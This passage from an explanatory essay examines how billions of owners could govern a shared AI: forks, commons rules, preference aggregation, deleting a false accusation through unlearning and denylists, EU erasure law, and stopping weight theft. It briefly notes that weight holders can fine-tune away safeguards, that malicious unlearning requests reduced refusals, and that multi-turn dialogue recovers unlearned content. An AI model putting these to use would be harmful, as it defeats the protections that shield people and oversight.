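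Ether holders voted through a tool called carbonvote, which weighted each vote by the amount of ether the voter held. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) puts support for the rewrite at 87.28% and raises the question of what happens to the other 12.72%. On 20 July the new version of the blockchain moved about 12 million ether into an account from which the fund's investors could recover their money. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that about 85% of miners, the people whose computers process transactions, were using the new version. Fortune (2016) reported that the developers had lobbied for the change.

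The dissenters kept the original version running. In August, Ethereum Classic (2016) published a declaration of independence on behalf of "a community of sovereign individuals". According to *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), the foundation chose to support the new version but did not object to other people using the code. Both networks still exist in 2026. The split was fairly painless because anyone who held ether beforehand had the same amount on both networks afterwards.

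Some organisations plan for such splits. Nouns DAO auctions one membership token a day and spends the proceeds jointly. Its rules let dissatisfied members fork and take their share of the money. According to *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026), the owners of 472 tokens left in the first fork, apparently in part because they disagreed about spending. The rule protects a minority from a wasteful majority, but it also lets members cash out and abandon the project.

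If the owners of an AI can copy it, they could end their dispute over accusations by forking it, with one group adopting Open and the other Closed. But this wouldn't help the builder, because the first group's version would still repeat the false report to anyone who asked about her. Conitzer and colleagues compare splitting an AI to diners who can't agree on a restaurant and go to different ones. They warn that, unlike the diners, the resulting AIs may have to deal with each other and could come into conflict.

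### Nested and overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities have shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them, by limiting who may use them and how. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that people will ruin any resource they hold in common, because each person gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the harm. Ostrom showed that this is true when anyone can take as much as they like.

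Garrido-Merchán lists eight features that Ostrom found in arrangements that lasted:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions and link what people take to what they contribute
- a say in the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
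- governments that let the users organise themselves
- several layers of organisation for larger systems

Farmers in eastern Spain have used such layers to share water for nearly a thousand years, according to the Cosmos Institute. Local associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral settles disputes between communities.

Authorities can also overlap. A Cosmos Institute essay suggests that professional bodies should govern the use of AI in their own fields. For example, oncologists could set standards for AI in cancer medicine. Insurers could then charge doctors more for ignoring the standards, and hospitals could refuse to buy systems that don't meet them. In a network of specialists, a body of court archivists might set the rules for criminal records, and the builder would know where to complain. One reader objected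 that a profession might call an AI unsafe in order to protect its members' jobs.

The Cosmos Institute is much less hopeful about networks of community-owned AIs. It is often unclear who belongs to a community, and organised minorities can take over its decisions. Someone also has to pay for the computers, enforce common standards and settle disputes between communities. The institute's essay argues that voluntary agreements can't meet these needs because communities lack the money, expertise and legal authority.

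Garrido-Merchán checked existing shared AI projects for each of Ostrom's eight features and judged graduated penalties among the least developed. Most projects can only expel a member who breaks the rules. Hospitals that train a model together, for instance, have no milder penalty for a member that sends corrupted updates. In an anonymous network, an expelled member can return with a new key.

Ostrom's communities were far smaller than a network with billions of owners, but if each group has 1,000 members and sends one delegate to the group above it, three layers are enough for a billion people. However, a small minority could then control decisions at the top. A proposal backed by just over half the members in just over half the groups at each level could pass with the support of only about an eighth of all owners. Local groups would therefore do better to send upwards only the decisions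 that must be made jointly.

### Training one model on many people's preferences

The owners of a jointly trained model also can't vote on every answer it gives. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to behave as people want. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when people disagree, this process combines their preferences in a way that is hard to see and may be flawed.

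Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer separately, the usual kind of reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count, a familiar voting method, does. It therefore tends to favour answers acceptable to most people over ones that some love and others hate, which may make a model bland. It can also have the same weakness as the vote on Open-2. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the training data can affect which answers the model learns to prefer.

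Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a voting method openly. A jury could rank several answers to each question, and developers could combine the rankings by a published method before training. To represent more people, a model could learn how people with different characteristics rate answers and predict the ratings of a simulated population. It might also simulate a vote each time a user asks a question. This could work for billions of owners, since only a sample would need to give their opinions. But the model's predictions would in effect replace everyone else's votes, and whoever trained the model could influence the result.

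People could also draft general rules for a model. In a method called constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to judge and revise answers, and developers then train a model on the results. Conitzer and colleagues mention Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which the public helped choose the principles. A panel could draft such principles for billions of owners, but they would sometimes conflict, and someone would have to decide which took priority. Owners who ran their own specialist models could also ignore the principles, whereas a single company can apply them to every copy of a model it hosts.

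There is little evidence on how joint control of an AI would work in practice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found that decentralised governance had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community".

### Rules built into the protocol

If owners can ignore a rule, the network could refuse to carry out actions that break it. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) recommend this approach for AI systems whose owners are anonymous or unable to control them. They compare it to a barrier between two lanes of a road, which works whether or not drivers know the law.

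Two draft standards for AI agents on Ethereum build rules into a protocol. ERC-8004 sets up registers of agents' identities and reputations, and unlisted agents can't be found by others or build a reputation. ERC-8183 withholds payment for a job until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done it. A protocol could similarly block any accusation that lacked a signed link to a court record, and billions of owners would then need to agree on the rule only once. But the protocol would check only that the signature was valid, so it could still let through an accusation linked to a record about another woman with the builder's name.

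Protocol designers can gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions:

- **Legitimacy:** the designers need proper authority to make the rules.
- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrades, forks or expiry dates.
- **Transparency:** the designers must explain the rules and their trade-offs in ordinary language as well as publishing the code.
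- **Non-domination:** nobody should be able to use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

Bittensor partly meets the transparency condition, since anyone can compare an upgrade with the published code. It does badly on the other three as long as the Triumvirate controls the upgrades.

With billions of owners, legitimacy would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Hu and Rong acknowledge that votes by token holders favour the wealthy, attract few voters and exclude people who have no tokens. Contestability is also difficult, because a low turnout requirement would let an organised minority take over the protocol, while a high one may leave a bad rule in place for years because too few people vote. Giving rules expiry dates would remove bad rules that nobody renewed, but also good ones.

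Agents could also move to a network with looser rules. Hu and Rong think governments could manage this by regulating the relatively few people and companies that networks depend on, such as chip makers and the maintainers of major blockchains. But those people and companies would then become control points that the owners had not chosen.

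## What does deletion mean when no one can remove every copy?

Even if billions of owners agreed to delete the false report about the builder, many would have little reason to do it. Abram Demski raised a version of this problem in July 2011, during the mailing-list discussion of Competitive Message Routing, a design in which peers pass messages to whoever seems likely to want them. The design assumed that the average message has negative value, so Demski asked why peers would pass messages on instead of deleting them.

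Mahoney replied that the value is negative only on average, and that some information is worth having for some people. Most of the cost also falls on humans, whose time is much more expensive than storage. Compression reduces the cost of storage further, but a person has to read every message at full length. Even at $50 a terabyte, storing a 3-kilobyte news report costs less than a millionth of a dollar. If an owner's time is worth $20 an hour, spending ten seconds deciding whether to delete the report costs more than five cents.

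Part of the answer, as Demski had suggested, is that a message one peer would discard may be valuable to another that is building up expertise. Most peers have no use for a report about the builder, but a peer that specialises in local tradespeople does. This is bad for her, because the network would send questions about builders to that peer.

### Five kinds of deletion

An owner who agrees to "delete" the report could mean several things. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, stresses that deleting a record, suppressing an answer and removing a record's influence on later behaviour are different outcomes that each need their own evidence.

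| What the owner does | What it affects | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the stored record | One database | Summaries, caches and backups; other owners' copies |
| Removes its influence from a model's weights | One copy of the model | Traces that some questions or settings bring back; older versions of the model |
| Destroys the key to an encrypted record | Every copy still encrypted with that key | Anything that somebody has already decrypted |
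| Withdraws a component | Everything the component supplied | Replies that other components stored; downloaded copies |
| Makes the item hard to find | Searches through the routers and interfaces that take part | The item itself |

Destroying a key is the only one of these that can affect copies on other people's machines, because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. But an AI must decrypt a report to use it, and any component that has read the report may have kept a readable version.

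Even erasing a record from a single system can be difficult. Xu and colleagues give the example of an old address that passes from a record into a summary of the person's profile, then into a stored reply. They also describe an experiment in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 long chat histories and then tried to extract them from an AI's memory. Deleting only the original messages left a worst leakage score of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another, because the memory also held summaries of the messages. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage. It fell to zero only when the researchers purged both the messages and the summaries, or replaced the secrets with markers recording that something had been there.

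### How many copies survive

Suppose that 1,000 nodes hold the report and that each independently deletes it with probability 0.99. The expected number of surviving copies is

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10,

and the chance that none survives is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

For a 50% chance of removing every copy, each holder would have to succeed 99.93% of the time, and for a 99% chance, 99.999% of the time.

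Deletion still makes the report harder to find. If a share s of all nodes still serves it, a search of n random nodes finds it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s is 1%, a search of 10 nodes succeeds about 10% of the time, and a search of 100 succeeds about 63% of the time. Reducing s to 0.1% lowers the success rate of the 100-node search to about 10%. Partial deletion therefore protects the builder much better from a neighbour's casual question than from an agent that searches thoroughly.

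These figures assume that holders act independently, which they often won't. If all 1,000 nodes run the same program, and a bug makes one deletion request in 100 fail on all of them, the average number of surviving copies is still ten, but each request has a 99% chance of removing every copy and a 1% chance of removing none. But if five owners refuse to delete the report, the chance of removing every copy is zero, however careful the other 995 are.

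Searches aren't random either, so if the only surviving copy belongs to the specialist in local tradespeople, a well-routed question may reach it on the first attempt.

Copies can also spread again. A node in Mahoney's network discards a message it already has, but a node that has deleted the message without keeping a record of it will accept it as new. If the ten survivors each send the report to two random nodes, and every node that newly receives it does the same, about 80% of the network will end up with it again. Xu and colleagues warn that a copy that was offline during a deletion can restore the item when it reconnects. A node can avoid accepting a deleted item again by keeping a short code calculated from its contents, called a fingerprint, and refusing anything that matches.

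### Removing a report from a model's weights

If a model learned the report in training, its owner has no single entry to delete. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Xu and colleagues give a strict definition. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

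U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F).

Training involves chance, so the definition compares the range of models each route could produce, not two particular models. Retraining without F meets it by construction, but costs about as much as training the first time. Most practical methods instead adjust the existing weights to make a sum like this one small:

λ_f × (penalty for remembering F) + λ_r × (error on the data to keep).

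The two λs set the weight of each goal. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on F. Without the second term, this can ruin the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's performance on the material it was meant to retain. Adding the second term limited the loss to 18%.

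Developers therefore keep the changes small, which makes them easy to undo by accident. Rounding the weights to save memory, known as quantisation, can undo them. Zhang and colleagues found that when the unlearning method also protected other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to 4 bits per weight, they kept 83%. In one test on the Harry Potter novels, the figure rose from 13% to 89%.

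The rounding step for a block of weights is

Δ = (largest weight in the block) ÷ 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.1. Suppose that unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model is the same as if nobody had changed that weight. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to about 0.319 and 0.331, which preserves the change. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of weights fell into the same 4-bit step before and after standard unlearning.

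Newer work hasn't solved the problem. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods on an 8-billion-weight model and found that rounding to 8 bits was harmless but rounding to 4 bits still restored forgotten content. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. *DurableUn* and *QUAIL* both propose training methods that account for the rounding in advance. This matters for an AI run by its owners because people commonly compress models to 4 bits to fit them on their own computers. An owner could install the corrected model in good faith and bring the false report back by compressing it.

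Ordinary conversation can also recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove from a model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked models to correct their own answers, or led up to a question through earlier dialogue. This often recovered knowledge that single questions had not revealed. Stronger unlearning appeared more robust, often because it had made the model's behaviour rigid rather than removed the knowledge.

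Xu and colleagues describe one of the few attempts to remove the same material from both a model's weights and a separate memory. After researchers targeted 100 medical questions for removal, searches of the memory no longer returned the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly. It may have inferred some of the answers from general medical knowledge. An accusation against a particular builder would be harder to infer, so a model that still repeated it after deletion would almost certainly have kept some trace of the report or found another copy.

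### Unlearning across many owners

If many owners run their own copies of a model, each owner has to run unlearning on their copy or install a corrected version. Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues compare need examples of the text to forget, so asking every owner to unlearn the report could mean sending it to all of them, including those who had never seen it.

The owners of a jointly trained model can't remove the report's influence just by subtracting the contribution of whoever supplied it, because later contributions build on it. In the second round of training, every node starts from weights that include the unwanted contribution, so everyone else's later changes depend on it. To undo it properly, the owners would have to return to the round before it arrived and repeat the rest of the training.

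They could reduce the computation needed to repeat the run by saving every node's updates, perhaps using them as a rough guide. In the Covenant-72B run, this would have required storing over 30 gigabytes every round, even after compression. The saved updates would also contain traces of the material that people later wanted to remove.

Deletion requests can do damage. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which malicious requests made a model forget too much or made it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A roofing company, for example, might ask the network to forget its competitors. Somebody therefore has to check who is asking and whether the request is justified, which is difficult on a network where participants are identified only by their keys.

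The survey found no study that tested removal across agents' plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independently owned agents together. An owner who confirms a deletion request may be confirming only that it arrived, so the requester would need some way to inspect the component or test its answers.

### Modules that owners can leave out

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping each owner's data in a separate part of the model from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, does this with a mixture of experts. Each layer of the model contains several modules, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token.

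The group first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner would then take a copy, add a new module beside the public one in every layer, and train only the new modules on private data. Because every owner trains alongside the same fixed model, the new modules learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. Without this step, the average score in a smaller test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

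Each owner i also supplies a list of numbers, r_i, that describes the subject of its data. When the model processes a token x, the router gives each module the score

score_i = r_i · x,

which is high when the token resembles that owner's subject. The modules with the highest scores process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. To remove an owner's data, somebody deletes that owner's modules and r_i, and the remaining model works without further training.

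Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven simulated private collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of merging separately trained models. The abstract reports a 41% improvement over the public model, but the averages above give an improvement of about 24%.

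Separation can lower performance. In the test with four collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, and a model trained on all the data together, with twice as much computation, averaged 51.5. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, the jointly trained model averaged 46.3. When the researchers removed the news module, FlexOlmo became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

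This is a much better way to remove data than unlearning, since nobody has to search the weights for traces of the news collection. The one small exception is an optional step the researchers offer, which tunes the router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones. This step could leave a faint influence of one collection in the routing of others. Skipping it lowers the average from 52.4 to 51.3.

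FlexOlmo would help the builder less than it helps the owner of a news archive. If the report is one of millions in the archive, the owner has to withdraw the whole module or retrain it without the report. Retraining takes fairly little compute, because a module is trained on only a twentieth as many tokens as the public model. But if the report was in the public text, every module was trained alongside a model that had already learned from it, and removing it exactly would mean retraining the public model and every module from scratch.

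Withdrawing a module also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and the researchers have published FlexOlmo's weights. An owner could instead keep the module on its own node and let other people's models call it over the internet. But if each of FlexOlmo's 32 layers had to call the remote module, at 30 milliseconds each way, one token would take nearly two seconds and a 400-word answer about 17 minutes.

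Unlearning, erasing a record and deleting a module have the same limit, because they change only the files an owner controls and leave copies on other people's disks intact. Publishing a corrected version may even draw attention to the removed item. Xu and colleagues note that comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal what its developer removed, and anyone who kept the old version can make that comparison.

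### Denylists and broken connections

When people can't delete something everywhere, they often agree not to pass it on. A denylist is a shared list of items that participating nodes refuse to store, serve or route. Denylists are easiest to apply in content-addressed storage, where a file's address is a fingerprint of its contents. Identical files have the same address on every node, so one entry covers every copy. The best-known network of this kind is the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS). The operators of its main public gateways, which let web browsers fetch files from the network, use a denylist called Bad Bits. Other node owners can choose whether to use it.

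Changing a comma gives a file a new address that isn't on the list. Language models make this weakness much worse, because they can generate the same accusation in thousands of different wordings. A filter could compare meanings instead of exact words, but "she was convicted of fraud" and "she was never convicted of fraud" are about the same subject and differ by only one word, so a strict filter might block the correction along with the accusation.

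Email servers usually block senders instead of individual messages. When another server connects, the receiving server can look up its network address on a blocklist run by an organisation such as Spamhaus. Whoever runs the receiving server decides which lists to use and whether to reject the mail or mark it as suspicious. Rewording a message doesn't get around the block, but the block also affects innocent people who share the sender's server. A network of AI components could stop calling a database that repeatedly served false accusations, but it would also lose access to the database's accurate records.

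Federated social networks use a similar method. Mastodon consists of thousands of servers with different owners, whose users can follow one another across servers. In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, moved to Mastodon's software, and the owners of many other servers refused to exchange posts with it. Gab kept operating, but people on those servers no longer saw its posts. Blocking a server can also make deletion harder. When an author deletes a post, their Mastodon server sends other servers a request to remove their copies, and a server that the others have blocked may never receive it.

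These methods reduce the chance that someone finds an item, and they work best when a few intermediaries handle most of the traffic. Suppose routers carrying 95% of requests apply a denylist that covers the report. If 1% of nodes still serve it and an agent searches 100 nodes for each request, an unfiltered request has a 63% chance of finding it, so only about 3% of all requests will (5% of 63%). If thousands of small routers shared the traffic equally, 95% of them would have to apply the denylist for the same result. The builder is therefore easier to protect when the network is less distributed.

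### The law on erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. They can demand that an organisation delete their personal data if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include cases where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression or required by another law.

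Under Article 17, an organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others processing the data that the person wants the links and copies erased. It doesn't have to erase every copy itself. A distributed network could do this fairly well, provided somebody is responsible for sending the notices. These duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data, and it may be unclear who that is when nobody runs the whole system.

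The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has applied these rules to blockchains, where deleting one record is especially hard. The latest version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted on 7 July, requires organisations to plan for erasure when they design a system and states that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

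The board advises organisations to keep personal data off the blockchain and store only something like a keyed fingerprint on it. If somebody deletes the original data and the key, what remains should no longer identify anyone. The board is more cautious about putting encrypted data on the blockchain and later destroying the key, because the key may already have leaked and someone may eventually break the encryption if the blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. The board also treats encrypted personal data as personal data, so the legal duties continue.

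The board's most contested point is that if an organisation has made no provision for deletion, compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain". Responding to the draft, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that it overlooked the permanence that defines the technology and did not reflect how blockchains operate. They have a point, since no organisation could delete Ethereum. But the board can reply that nobody had to put the builder's name on Ethereum.

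The objections had little effect. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final text differs from the draft mainly in clarified terms and minor corrections. The board also kept its preference for permissioned blockchains, in which an authority decides who may take part. The EDPB (2026) defended this preference in its consultation report, arguing that such systems make it easier to allocate responsibilities. Designers of a permissionless AI network should probably expect regulators to reason the same way, even if the network doesn't use a blockchain.

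For models, there is also the question of whether the weights contain personal data at all. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone, using any means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract training data about a person directly or obtain it by querying the model.

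Shi and colleagues' tests show how difficult this could be to judge. They gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from its mathematics collection and let it try ten times to continue each one. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the collection. Most of the collection was safe from this attack, but exposing 0.7% of a collection of medical records would be serious. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights. The law firm Gornitzky (2026) reports that the board has drafted guidelines on anonymisation. These may help regulators decide such cases.

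When a developer has used personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the training data. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The EDPB adds that the developer may have to notify organisations that use the model, and that those organisations should check how the developer obtained the data. An order to erase a model would end a service that one company hosts, but it would be much less effective against an open-weight model with thousands of copies, some in countries where the GDPR doesn't apply.

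### Whose deletion requests should count?

The copies that frustrate the builder also protect people from censorship. Suppose a minister really was convicted of fraud and wants the court report to disappear. A network that can remove every copy of the false report about the builder can also remove every copy of the true one about the minister, and five owners who can save the true report by refusing to delete it can save the false one the same way. Nothing in the storage system distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to look at the evidence.

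Supporters of censorship-resistant networks worry that the people who decide what goes on a shared denylist will eventually serve whoever has the most power. Their concern is reasonable, because a denylist that nearly everyone uses lets its controller block content for nearly everyone. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that maintains a blocklist of child abuse images, added a Wikipedia article about a 1976 rock album because of the album's cover. Internet providers serving most British homes applied the list automatically, and their filters also accidentally prevented many people from editing Wikipedia. The foundation reversed its decision within days.

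Several competing lists would make such mistakes less damaging, since owners could drop a list they distrusted. But owners who wanted to keep the false report could also choose a list that omitted it. A compromise is to keep the shared list narrow, for example by admitting only what a court or an agreed tribunal has found to be false or unlawful. Each entry could show who added it and why, and expire unless somebody renewed it. Owners could still use stricter lists on their own nodes. With a narrow shared list, the builder would have to wait for a ruling, so a temporary block might be fair while the tribunal considered her case.

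Erasure also conflicts with record-keeping. The network needs logs to find out which component introduced the error, and an owner needs some record to prove that it deleted the report. But as Xu and colleagues point out, these records can preserve the information that people want to remove. EU laws on cryptocurrency and money laundering, which the EDPB mentions, also require certain businesses to keep records of customers' identities and transactions for at least five years after the relationship ends. A network could often reconcile erasure with record-keeping by recording that a component sold a reply on a certain date, but not the text of the reply.

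Fingerprints also help, but if the deleted item is a short statement, anyone can guess its wording, calculate the fingerprint and see whether it matches. A secret key would prevent this, which is why the EDPB recommends one. But every node that checks a denylist would need the key, so on a permissionless network it would have to be available to everyone. Owners can use secret keys for their private logs, but they should assume that people can test guesses against a public denylist.

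### What the builder could expect

A workable policy would promise the builder more than a request that others delete their copies, but less than global deletion. She could submit one complaint with her evidence and the question that produced the false reply. The EDPB similarly recommends that developers let people report when a model reproduces their data and show how to make it do so. The network's protocol would then pass her complaint to every registered component that might hold the report.

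Owners who had accepted the policy would have to erase the report, and any summaries or stored replies based on it, by a fixed date. They would keep a fingerprint of the report so they could reject any new copies. Routers and interfaces would block the report much sooner, perhaps within hours. The owner of a model that had learned the accusation would immediately filter it out of the model's answers and leave the report out of the next version's training data. Until that version is in use, the owner should tell her that the model still contains the claim and that a filter is blocking it.

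She should also receive an honest account of the results. Xu and colleagues propose reporting what share of all known places have been tested for the item, and in what share the tests found nothing. If there were 1,000 known holders, and tests of 900 found that 880 no longer served the report, the figures would be 90% and 88%. Neither figure would include copies nobody knew about, and the network would have to repeat the tests in case an old copy came back online.

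Deletion alone could leave her worse off in one respect, because nothing would contradict the surviving copies. She should also be able to ask for a signed correction. If half the nodes stored it, a search of ten random nodes would find the correction 99.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a report that survived on 1% of nodes. Agents would have to show the correction whenever they found both it and the report. Some people would rather not have their name next to the word "fraud" even in a denial, so she should decide whether a correction is published.

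The policy could also help with the harm already done. Deletion from the network won't change what the man who asked about her, or the neighbours he warned, now believe. But if the interface has kept a record of who received the false reply, it can send him the correction with a request to pass it on. Owners therefore have a good reason to keep such records for a few months before deleting them.

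## Can owners be kept from copying the system and changing it?

The policy that would protect the builder works only on nodes whose owners follow it. Anyone with a complete copy of the model could run it privately, without the filter, and keep telling people that she was convicted of fraud. Every other rule the owners might adopt has the same weakness. Goertzel notes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

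Owners also have a financial reason to prevent copying. Training a leading model is expensive, and people who contribute computers will want a share of the income. A contributor who copied the whole model could undercut the network because they had paid only a small part of the training costs. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, written for Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B. They propose a way for many owners to train and run a model together without any of them obtaining all its weights.

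### One stage per node

Splitting a model by layers already gives some protection. Each contributor's node in the Pluralis-8B run held only one of the model's seven stages, and a single stage can't answer a question by itself.

But an attacker could collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new identities, which Long and colleagues call a piecewise Sybil attack. If the network assigns nodes to stages at random, the attacker's chance of getting every stage is

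[1 − (1 − p)^(R × n)]^S,

where p is the attacker's share of all nodes, R is the number of nodes holding each stage, n is the number of rounds of assignment, and S is the number of stages. Suppose that the attacker has one node in a thousand and that ten nodes hold each of seven stages. The chance is about 4% after 100 rounds and 99.97% after 1,000.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) counter this attack by changing the stages every so often, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result by 6 and the next begins by multiplying it by 10. Together they multiply by 60. The two nodes then pick a secret number, 2. The first multiplies its 6 by 2 and the second divides its 10 by 2, giving 12 and 5, which still multiply to 60. Next time they pick 5, and the numbers become 60 and 1. A thief who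 copied the first stage before these changes and the second stage after them would have 6 and 1, which multiply to 6 instead of 60.

A real model uses matrices, which are grids of numbers, instead of single numbers. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U is the first matrix of the next, the nodes pick a random matrix M and make the replacements

V → V M and U → M⁻¹ U.

M and its inverse M⁻¹ cancel out, so the model as a whole behaves as before. Both nodes then discard M. To combine stages from different times, a thief would need the product of all the matrices used in between. Long and colleagues tested a model with a billion weights, in which each of these matrices had about 4.2 million entries, far too many to guess.

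Neighbouring nodes do know the latest M, so a thief could undo a single change. The network therefore makes newcomers wait for two changes before they join. In transformers, the design behind most language models, each layer also carries its input forward alongside its output, which ties every stage to the matrices on both sides of it. The thief then needs all the stages from within three consecutive changes. Over n changes, the chance of getting them is roughly

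n × [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S,

as long as the result is small. With the same figures as before, it is about one in 50 million after 1,000 changes, and one in 50,000 after a year of changes every 30 seconds.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share of the nodes grows. With 1% of the nodes instead of 0.1%, the attacker would succeed after about four days on average. At that share, 3pR is above the limit of about 0.2 that the paper treats as safe. The formula is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that the network reshuffles every node at every change, whereas Long and colleagues would keep nodes where they are. Using 30 stages instead of seven would make the attack hopeless even at 1%. Keeping more copies of each stage makes the network more reliable but the stages easier to steal.

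### What the tests found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. The models predicted text as well as before, as long as each node kept a high-precision copy of its weights on disk. Without that copy, rounding errors built up in the lower-precision formats until the models were useless. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds made answers about 3% slower and took 10% more graphics memory.

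Training worked too, on three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and took only 1.6% longer. But the method needs a suitable training algorithm, such as Muon, which the tests used. The widely used AdamW, which trained Pluralis-8B, is unsuitable because it keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes their plus and minus signs, which a node needs to convert the average when the matrices change.

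A thief with a full set of mismatched stages could try to repair them by further training. In a test, a model with mismatched stages at first predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. Bringing it to a reasonable standard took at least 60% of the text needed to train a model from scratch, and a somewhat higher standard took at least 80%. At the 60% rate, repairing a model that cost $100 million to train would cost at least $60 million. However, the test treated every layer as a separate stage, which created a mismatch at every layer. A model split into seven stages has only six boundaries, so it might be cheaper to repair.

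A thief could also calculate the missing matrices from the numbers that pass between stages. If the same text goes through the model twice, at different times, those numbers differ only by the missing product, which the thief can recover with ordinary algebra. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the inputs vary so much and the network sends them to nodes at random, but that seems too optimistic for a public service. An attacker who was also a customer could submit the same few pages repeatedly, and with ten copies of each stage, about one request in ten would reach the attacker's node. The paper's defence is to look for nodes with abnormal outputs, but the attacker's node would produce normal ones, so the network would have to check for repeated requests instead.

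All the experiments ran on a single machine, so they don't show how well the method would work among strangers on the internet. The security argument also depends on most participants being honest.

### Splitting a secret

Cryptography can give stronger guarantees, but Long and colleagues rejected it for a whole model because it would require too much computation. Goertzel proposes using it only for the small part of an AI that decides how to reason. His approach, which he calls "cryptographic laterality", relies on secret sharing, a technique Adi Shamir published in 1979.

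Suppose that three owners want to share the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it but one alone can't. They use a line that starts at 7 and has a random slope, such as

y = 7 + 4x.

The owners receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two owners can work out the slope from their two points and follow the line back to 7 at x = 0. An owner who knows only the 11 can't do this, because a line through one point could start anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives no clue. A system that requires k owners instead of two uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients.

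The owners can also calculate with secrets that none of them knows, which is called threshold computation. Suppose they share the number 5 in the same way, using y = 5 + 2x, so their shares are 7, 9 and 11. Each owner adds their shares of the two secrets, which gives 18, 24 and 30. Any two of these results are enough to work out 12, the sum of the secrets, though nobody has revealed the 7 or the 5. Addition is easy because each owner can do it alone, but to multiply two secrets, the owners have to exchange messages. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token, so few people would try to run a whole one this way.

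### Goertzel's proposal

At any point in an argument, the logic engine in Hyperon, Goertzel's AI framework, can usually choose among many next steps. Making that choice is called inference control, and Goertzel considers it the hardest part of making logical reasoning work at scale. The system would learn it by reasoning slowly at first, recording which steps helped and reusing the successful patterns. He expects the most powerful patterns to come from combining many subjects, so a copy that had learned only from biology would be much less capable.

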